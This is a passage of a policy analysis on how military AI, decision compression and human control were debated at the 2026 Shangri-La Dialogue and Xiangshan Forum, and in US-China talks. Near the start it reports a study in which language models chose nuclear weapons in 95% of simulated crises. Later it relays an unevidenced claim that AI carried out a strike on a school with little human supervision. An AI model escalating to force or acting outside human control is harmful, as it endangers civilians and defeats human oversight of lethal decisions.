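Zakria was more concerned about people making bad decisions under pressure than about a machine launching missiles by itself. The AI Frontiers commentary *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), published ten days later, argues that the second concern gets too much attention. It discusses an alarming result from a King's College London study, in which language models turned to nuclear weapons 95% of the time in simulated crises. No government has to give a language model control of its missiles,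 but almost any government could run short of time in a crisis.

Pakistan recently experienced such a crisis in its four-day conflict with India, another nuclear power, in May 2025. Zakria complained that the region lacked robust mechanisms for managing crises, and Dawn's *Pakistan's 'resolute response' in May 2025 conflict* (2026) credits American intervention with the ceasefire. But his prepared speech gave no example from the conflict of AI rushing anyone into a decision. He praised Pakistan's combined use of cyber operations, electronic warfare, surveillance and space systems, the kind of capabilities that speed up war. His argument about compression is plausible, but he offered it as a warning, with little evidence from the conflict.

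He called for human oversight of decisions to use force, especially in systems with strategic effects, and for shared norms that would require it for autonomous weapons. He also asked for technical talks between states and better crisis communication. In the recording *Pakistan's Lt Gen Zakria Speaks on Strategic Stability at Singapore Summit*, he adds that direct communication matters more as the time for decisions shrinks. In the example above, a hotline would help only if the call was answered within three minutes.

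### Eichelsheim and Spoljaric on AI in current wars

Eichelsheim also called AI "a huge risk in escalation", but thought it was too late to keep it out of war. He said that he was "not naive" and that armed forces were already using AI, for example in Ukraine, where it helps to anticipate Russian attacks.

According to The Next Web's *AI eclipsed nuclear weapons as the dominant threat*, the Pentagon confirmed that "advanced AI tools" helped its personnel sift data and make faster targeting decisions in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign in the war with Iran. The operation had struck more than 13,000 targets, a total that counts every target whether or not AI helped to find it.

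These cases show that AI is in use, but they are weaker evidence that it causes escalation. Both wars involve forces that were already fighting, while the compression argument is mostly about the hours or minutes before someone decides to start or widen a war. Ukraine's use of AI may even be evidence against that argument, because a defender who can predict an attack has more time to prepare.

Spoljaric was the only panellist from outside defence and security. She said "we don't know where the trigger is pulled" and added that it could be thousands of kilometres away. She said AI might one day help to protect civilians, but at present she saw "only the negative side".

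When the people who decide to fire are out of sight, the Red Cross faces a practical problem as well as a moral one. Spoljaric said it had become harder than ever to coordinate the safety of aid workers and civilians, largely because it was unclear where the decision-makers were, according to Mothership. An aid convoy that needs safe passage has to reach someone with the authority to hold fire. If software proposes the target in one place and an officer approves it in another, the local commander may not have that authority.

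AI isn't the only cause of this, since crews flew armed drones from other continents long before the current software existed. But it could make the problem worse by adding another step between the people who decide and the people who are hit. Spoljaric's deadline for a treaty on autonomous weapons had arrived, and The Next Web notes that no major military power had committed to binding restrictions.

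### Meng on AI targeting and no first use

Meng linked AI most directly to American conduct. He said that the United States and Israel had used AI to select more than a thousand targets in the first days of the Iran war. He accepted that this might make armed forces more effective, but warned that it could also send the war out of control.

The Pentagon's description is milder than Meng's. If AI "selected" the targets, machines were making something close to the decision to use force, whereas if it sifted data for people who then decided, the United States could say that humans remained in control. The distinction may matter little in practice, because a human can approve a target without having had time to question it. A single team approving 1,000 targets over three days, working around the clock, would have had a little over four minutes for each. This is only a rough guide, since the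 work was presumably divided among many people.

Meng's prepared speech was more general. Jiang (2026), in *Major powers urged to guard strategic stability*, quotes his warning against a "rules vacuum" in the military use of new technologies and his demand that control over war and weapons be "firmly kept in human hands". He mentioned a Chinese position paper at the United Nations and support for a binding agreement "when conditions are ripe". Like Zakria and Spoljaric, he asked for human control, but the reports of the session don't record him saying how much time or information a person needs for real control. They also don't record any comment from him on the PLA's own use of AI, an area where The Next Web notes that China is investing heavily.

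Meng reaffirmed China's policy of no first use, a promise to use nuclear weapons only if another state uses them first. Bloomberg reports that he believes the world would be safer if more countries made the same promise. According to The Next Web, he also proposed that the five recognised nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) negotiate a treaty to make the promise mutual. The Chinese state broadcaster's account, CCTV+'s *Chinese scholar calls for positive energy in maintaining global stability* (2026), mentions the policy but not the proposed treaty.

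Such a treaty could ease decision compression a little. A government that trusted its rival's promise would be more inclined to doubt a sudden warning of nuclear attack and wait for confirmation. But the warning itself would look like proof that the rival had broken the promise. A treaty among the five would also leave out India and Pakistan, even though the Pakistani general on the same panel had just described how unstable their rivalry was. And it would not cover conventional strikes like those on Iran, Meng's own example of the danger of AI.

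### Whether AI outranked nuclear weapons

Bloomberg reported that the dangers of AI eclipsed those of nuclear weapons in one discussion of strategic stability at the Dialogue. The Next Web's headline extended this claim to the whole summit, but the Dialogue did not formally rank AI above nuclear weapons. The Next Web's article also claimed that the panel spent most of its time on AI, whereas Bloomberg reported only that the conversation kept returning to it and that nuclear weapons "still featured heavily".

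The speeches support the more cautious version. Meng told the audience that the threat of nuclear war was "close at hand" and called on the countries with the largest arsenals to restart disarmament. Zakria described nuclear deterrence as one of the main influences on stability in South Asia. Both generals saw AI as partly a nuclear danger, because it could lead nuclear powers into a war that neither had time to think through. It therefore makes little sense to rank the two threats separately. Participants did not vote on a ranking or agree on a text.

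Hegseth's plenary speech that morning is another reason to doubt that AI dominated the whole conference. Mothership noticed that he didn't mention AI. The official transcript, *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at the 2026 Shangri-La Dialogue* (Hegseth, 2026), confirms this and contains no mention of autonomous weapons either. He talked about allies' defence budgets, arms production and the balance of power with China. The transcript doesn't cover his answers to questions afterwards.

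Hegseth cited Epic Fury as an example of American resolve but didn't mention the AI tools that his department had used in it. On the same day, he joined the Australian and British ministers in announcing an AUKUS project to develop unmanned undersea vehicles. His omission of AI therefore doesn't mean that the Pentagon is uninterested in it. He also defended regular contact between the American and Chinese armed forces as a way to "reduce the risk of miscalculation", which is close to what Zakria wanted. Meng had accused the United States of letting AI choose targets, but Hegseth didn't explain in his speech how American officers check what the software proposes.

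### Why undersea cables got an agreement and AI did not

The Dialogue produced no agreement on military AI. On the day of the panel, however, Singapore and its partners launched the Guiding Principles for Underwater Infrastructure Defence Exchanges (GUIDE), a framework that covers telecommunications and energy cables. BritCham Singapore's *Chan Chun Sing calls for more partnerships with like-minded countries* describes it as the first cross-regional initiative of its kind. Members will share information that could give early warning of security incidents.

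Concern about undersea cables had grown quickly. Marles, the Australian minister, told the conference that many cables had been cut since 2024, notably in the Baltic Sea and the Taiwan Strait. Ships dragging their anchors had often done the damage, and he clearly implied that it wasn't always accidental. About 15 cables connect Australia to its allies and the world economy. A cable researcher writing for the Lowy Institute found an urgency in the plenaries, private meetings and corridors that had been missing in earlier years, but thought civilian measures mattered more than military ones.

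GUIDE is a voluntary agreement on cables, which MINDEF presents as a way to prepare for practical cooperation later. The governments launched it on the sidelines of the Dialogue and the other delegations had no part in it, so it isn't an agreement of the Dialogue itself. Nobody brought even a modest text of this kind on AI to Singapore.

Cables are an easier subject than military AI because the countries that depend on a cable all lose when someone cuts it, and they can share warnings without giving up a weapon. Under limits on military AI, armed forces would have to give up speed that they think may win them a war, and trust their rivals to do the same. Verification would also be difficult because an outsider can't easily see whether an officer examined a target or just pressed a button.

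There is also disagreement about when to make rules. Singapore's defence minister, Chan Chun Sing, described a "Regulation Paradox" in his plenary speech. In *Defence Diplomacy in a Time of Digital Threats*, Tan (2026) explains it as a choice between regulating early, which may stifle innovation, and regulating late, when habits have become hard to reverse. Nushirwan bin Zainal Abidin of Malaysia's National Security Council compared AI with telecommunications, where countries eventually settled on common standards, but he didn't expect AI standards to converge soon, saying that humans "are stupid in that way".

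Tan thinks the Dialogue is too broad for such work and recommends more specialised meetings, such as Singapore's annual Digital Defence Symposium. He isn't a neutral judge, because his school, RSIS, helps organise that symposium. But the Dialogue's record since 2018 gives his view some support, because speakers have repeatedly called for human control without settling what it requires.

Governments could copy parts of GUIDE for AI, for instance by exchanging information about false alarms and software failures. This would resemble the technical talks that Zakria proposed and be much easier to agree on than a treaty. But while like-minded countries can do a lot to protect their own cables without their rivals, decision compression is most dangerous between enemies. An exchange about false alarms would do little for South Asia unless India and Pakistan both joined.

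## The Beijing Xiangshan Forum on military AI, 2018 to 2026

Xiangshan took up AI in the same year as the Dialogue, with a panel in October 2018 on "artificial intelligence and the conduct of warfare". Before the meeting, Pham (2018), in *Will the Revamped Xiangshan Forum Displace the Shangri-La Dialogue?*, suspected that China wanted to calm fears about its own military AI and shape the rules early. Pham is suspicious of Beijing throughout the article, and some of what Chinese speakers said later that year was unlikely to calm those fears.

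### From 2018 to 2025

Gregory Allen quotes two of the 2018 speeches in *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), a report for CNAS, a Washington think tank. Major General Ding Xiangrong, a senior official in the office of China's top military body, said China aimed to "narrow the gap" with the leading military powers through information technology and "intelligent technology". The next day Zeng Yi, an executive at one of the country's largest arms companies, predicted that "there will be no people fighting" on future battlefields. He expected lethal autonomous weapons to be common by 2025 and called the growing military use of AI inevitable. He compared weapons to a body's hands and AI to its brain, and thought a cluster of AI systems might replace a human-dominated command structure.

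Allen heard more concern in private. One Chinese official told him that AI would "lower the threshold of military action", because a state may be more willing to attack if it risks no soldiers. A senior scholar at a PLA think tank supported something like arms control for military robots, but expected it to be unusually difficult because AI is cheap, spreads easily and is hard to monitor.

Yao Yunzhu, a retired PLA major general, made the first of these points publicly at the 2019 forum. Huang reports in *Xiangshan Forum in Beijing asks whether military AI will make war more acceptable* that she said sending machines to fight could make war more acceptable and easier because it would save soldiers' lives. The government in Yao's scenario has plenty of time to decide, unlike one under decision compression, and chooses war because it expects to lose few soldiers. Human control of weapons wouldn't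 help much here, since humans would be choosing the war.

The ICRC has also taken part for years. Its article *A humanitarian perspective on military AI*, from shortly before the 2023 forum, warned that AI could worsen the harm civilians suffer from cyber operations and information warfare. It called AI directing decisions on nuclear weapons one of the most worrying ideas, and urged states to adopt new international rules on autonomous weapons. At one of the forums before 2026, Gilles Carbonnier, then a vice-president of the ICRC, called for a binding international mechanism for AI and other new technologies. Xie Siqiang, from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, recalled this approvingly in the armed forces' newspaper, PLA Daily, on the day the 2026 forum began.

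The 2025 forum held a seminar on technological innovation and the evolution of warfare. You Guangrong, a researcher at the same PLA academy, said that unmanned and AI-powered equipment was blurring the line between military and civilian uses (Li, 2025, *Experts urge global cooperation on security tech and AI governance*). A Pakistani speaker said a recent military parade had displayed China's advances in technology, but called China's forces "inherently non-aggressive", and an Armenian speaker said China had not fought wars abroad. Such praise from foreign guests supports the complaint that the forum selects a friendly audience.

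Chen Zhimin, a vice-president of Fudan University, argued at the same seminar that technological inequality was reducing developing countries' influence over AI rules. Jiang (2025) reports in *Experts call for cooperation on tech upgrades* that experts at the 2025 forum also wanted more open-source technology to keep the gap from widening. Inequality became a much more prominent concern at Xiangshan than at the Dialogue.

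### Dong Jun's opening speech in 2026

China's defence minister, Dong Jun, spoke briefly about AI in his opening speech on 16 September 2026. The fullest account is *中国防长出席2026年香山论坛* (2026), by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Dong warned of the military misuse of new fields of technology and of risks spreading from one field to another. He proposed security dialogues on AI, outer space and the deep sea, in which countries would assess risks, share experience and write rules.

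Dong's speech was mostly about multilateralism, historical memory and development. None of the six priorities that Feng and Li list from it is about technology, and Xinhua's summary reduces the passage on technology to a few words about governing "emerging fields". Dong asked for rules, but Sputnik's account doesn't mention any weapon or practice that he wanted them to forbid.

The day before, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told a congressional committee that the United States should preserve its technological lead and restrict other countries' access to advanced chips. Hürriyet Daily News' *China urges AI cooperation as US seeks to retain lead* reports the two speeches together, though Bessent was speaking mainly about the economy and Dong about security. The chip restrictions help explain why Chinese officials talk so much about equal access.

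### Proposals for governing military AI

Xiangshan's most detailed public discussion of AI that year took place on 15 September, in an interview session called "Strengthening International AI Safety Governance". The 2023 forum had held a discussion under almost the same title. The Chinese word for "safety" also means "security". The moderator, Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao, directs a strategy institute at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. According to CNAS, the Defence Ministry set up two large research centres for AI and unmanned systems at the university in 2018. The guests were Obaid Al Ketbi, a former general and assistant minister from the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and Vladimir Norov, a former foreign minister of Uzbekistan who later led the SCO.

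Al Ketbi wanted governments to set "clear red lines", especially for AI in military operations. Multinational AI companies working in conflict areas would have to undergo security audits and disclose who developed a system, who uses it and for what purpose. Feng and Shen report that under this plan governments would set the red lines, companies would take responsibility and experts would handle verification.

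Audits could answer the question Spoljaric raised in Singapore about who is behind an attack, at least when a private company supplied the software. They would be less useful for checking whether an officer had time to question a proposed target, because the armed forces hold those records. Al Ketbi also left open where the red lines should be. The UAE itself has bought a weapon that could be affected, the Blowfish A2, which CNAS reports was sold to it by the Chinese company Ziyan. The drone is available with missiles or machine guns, and Ziyan advertises that it can carry out precision strikes autonomously. A red line against all autonomous attacks would forbid that use, but one against weapons without any human supervision might not.

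Norov supported China's proposal for a world AI cooperation organisation. He said governments needed an institution for human oversight of AI, since national rules can't deal with risks that cross borders. The leading countries would have to be more open about their technology, and developing ones would receive infrastructure, training and expertise. He didn't want AI governance to be limited to technological powers.

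He thought a complete ban on military AI unrealistic, but said that nobody should give up effective human control. He worried that drones picking their own targets, or AI "hallucinations" (false outputs that look credible), could lead armed forces to misjudge one another. According to the state-run China Internet Information Center, he proposed a system for reporting high-risk military AI, modelled on nuclear controls, that would link governments, companies and research institutes.

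Nuclear launch notifications are a promising model for military AI, but a hard one to copy. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other before launching long-range ballistic missiles, so that neither would mistake a test for an attack. This works because a launch is a distinct event that the other side can detect and compare with the notice. An AI system, however, can change through a software update, which satellites cannot detect. Governments could still report visible events, such as a large exercise with autonomous drones or a malfunctioning drone that crosses a border. They would probably be much less willing to report weaknesses in the software that selects their targets.

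David Santoro, who heads the Pacific Forum, an American think tank, told the *Global Times* that AI arms control was not yet possible. He recommended dialogue about how each side views and uses the technology. He said this in an interview outside the session, so he wasn't answering Norov or Al Ketbi directly, but their proposals depend on the kind of verification that he presumably thinks is missing.

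Some Chinese experts see the same obstacle. On the afternoon of 16 September, Xiangshan held parallel sessions on arms control and on the military use of new technologies. Guo Xiaobing, an arms-control specialist at a Chinese state think tank, said there that the nuclear treaties are a poor guide because the new technologies develop quickly, have civilian uses and involve many different actors, which makes checks difficult. The PLA scholar had told Allen something similar in 2018.

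### Warnings and the closed seminar

The warnings at Xiangshan in 2026 were similar to those in Singapore that May. *AI military risks spark concern at China security conference* (Chu, 2026) quotes Pakistan's defence secretary, Muhammad Ali, who said that technology was "compressing the strategic timeline". He also raised the problem of disinformation. While AI speeds up decisions, false reports can destroy public trust before a government can respond. In a crisis, leaders might then face an angry public as well as a short deadline.

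Thailand's defence minister, Adul Boonthumjaroen, said the pressing question was how to build an international order, rather than who would be most powerful. Representatives of Bangladesh, Malaysia and Laos were also worried about AI. Jürg Lauber, a vice-president of the ICRC, said that human judgement and control became more urgent as weapons grew more autonomous. But he also described some benefits of AI, so he was a little more positive than Spoljaric had been in Singapore.

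Shang Shimin of the Academy of Military Science gave one of the bluntest Chinese warnings, telling a parallel session that humans were unwittingly giving up control of technology. PLA Daily also reported a broad complaint that new fields have too much "soft law", meaning voluntary principles, and no "hard law" that binds states. The complaint applies to much of what speakers propose at Xiangshan, including Dong's security dialogues.

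The programme also included a closed seminar on AI and future war, according to The Paper's *北约退役少将：AI尚未在战争中得到全面检验* (2026). The closed format may have allowed officers to speak more frankly, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the discussion went beyond the public speeches.

Carlos Branco, a retired Portuguese general who had worked at NATO headquarters, spoke to reporters instead. He said that AI had not yet been fully tested in war, which suggests that Zeng's forecast for 2025 was too early. He also said that AI had carried out an American strike on a school in the Iran war with almost no human supervision, and that a human supervisor would probably have stopped it. The article gives no evidence for this accusation, which conflicts with the Pentagon's account of AI as a tool that helps its personnel.

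### China's position

China's ambassador for disarmament, Shen Jian, summarised his government's position at the United Nations on 15 June 2026. *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026), from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, reports that he demanded that all relevant weapons remain under human control at all times. He also called for a framework that includes every country and works by consensus. At Xiangshan, Chinese speakers added that developing countries should have an equal voice and that no state should use AI to seek "absolute military hegemony".

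The UN appeals to countries that other forums leave out. Xie wanted it to be the "main channel" for AI governance. Shen asked only that it play an "appropriate role" in military AI, although the difference could be one of translation. A consensus rule gives small states a veto, but it also gives one to the United States, Russia and China, whose weapons a treaty would most need to limit.

Solving unequal access to AI could make loss of control worse, though Chinese speakers talk about the two as parts of one problem. Sharing civilian AI, training and expertise would help poorer countries and might give them the knowledge to take part in writing the rules. But the same technology can guide weapons, as You pointed out in 2025. If many more armed forces acquired fast targeting software, more governments would face the short deadlines that Pakistan's officials fear.

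### What China would forbid

The main objection to China's position is that "human control" barely constrains Beijing unless it forbids something the PLA wants. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) described the risks of military AI to strategic security, governance and ethics. The Next Web's *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021) dismissed the paper as "gibberish", because such a document should first make clear whether the country intends to build these weapons. That is too harsh, since governments rarely reveal their weapons plans in position papers, but the underlying complaint is fair because a state can describe the dangers at length without accepting a limit.

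In an earlier paper, from April 2018, China told the UN that it favoured prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons, but Allen found its definition so narrow that the ban would be "unnecessary and useless". For example, almost every country could sign a treaty that forbade only weapons that nobody can switch off after launch, because few commanders would want such a weapon. A drone that finds and attacks people by itself would remain legal as long as it had an off switch.

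China later divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states must prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they must regulate. In its 2023 article, the ICRC saw a parallel with its own approach, which also combines bans with restrictions. But the two could still disagree about nearly every actual weapon. The ICRC would ban all autonomous weapons that target people, and a Chinese category of "unacceptable" weapons as narrow as the 2018 definition would include few of those.

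In another paper for the UN talks, China (2022) called on states to use military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner" and to obey the law of armed conflict. It also asked them to balance "legitimate defense development" against humanitarian concerns. The second request leaves much room for the military modernisation that Ding described in 2018.

China replies that military AI is here to stay and therefore needs governing. Shen called its use an "irreversible trend" and said that China gives priority to preventing risks. This argument isn't just a Chinese excuse, since Norov agreed that a complete ban was unrealistic and the Dutch defence chief had said much the same in Singapore.

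This argument works well against a ban on all military AI, which few people propose, but less well against limits on particular weapons. In 1995 states agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people, under the UN convention to which China has submitted its papers on AI. Armed forces kept using lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. They could likewise keep AI for logistics or intelligence and give up weapons that choose human targets.

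China's own weapons programmes don't prove that its concern is insincere. Allen points out that states have often deplored arms races while taking part in them. A government may sincerely want nobody to have a weapon and still build it for fear that a rival will. Allen considered the narrow definition of 2018 stronger evidence of insincerity than the weapons. By that standard, China could answer much of the criticism by naming a weapon that it can build, would find useful and is prepared to give up. Neither Dong nor Shen is on record as naming one in 2026.

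### The UN and the US-China summits

States did discuss military AI elsewhere in 2026. The UN meeting where Shen spoke in June was one of a series of "informal exchanges" on AI in the military domain and its effects on international peace and security. These were meant for sharing views, not negotiating a treaty.

The United States and China also talked directly. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, shortly before the Dialogue, and twice more in the autumn. Chu reported on the last day of Xiangshan that the two countries still disagreed over how to control AI in military systems, including nuclear weapons. After the presidents' September summit, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

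The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front*. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in November that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

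If Bessent's description is accurate, the understanding is broader than the one Xi and President Biden reached in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House published that in its account of their meeting. The 2026 version would also cover conventional war, including the kind of targeting that Meng criticised in Singapore. But "involved" is weaker than "control". An officer who approves a list of targets without time to examine them is involved in the decision, and without a written text, either government can decide for itself whether that is enough.

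No evidence connects these understandings to either forum. The governments were already preparing for the September summit when a senior Pentagon official attended Xiangshan shortly before it. The similar wording isn't evidence of a connection either, because Chinese diplomats had used the phrase "human control" at the UN in June and the two presidents had agreed on human control for nuclear weapons in 2024.

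The incident channel could be more useful than the unwritten agreement, at least at first. If an autonomous drone strayed towards the other side's ships, officials could use the channel to explain that it was a malfunction, though this would help only if the other side believed them. They could do this without first settling what human control means.
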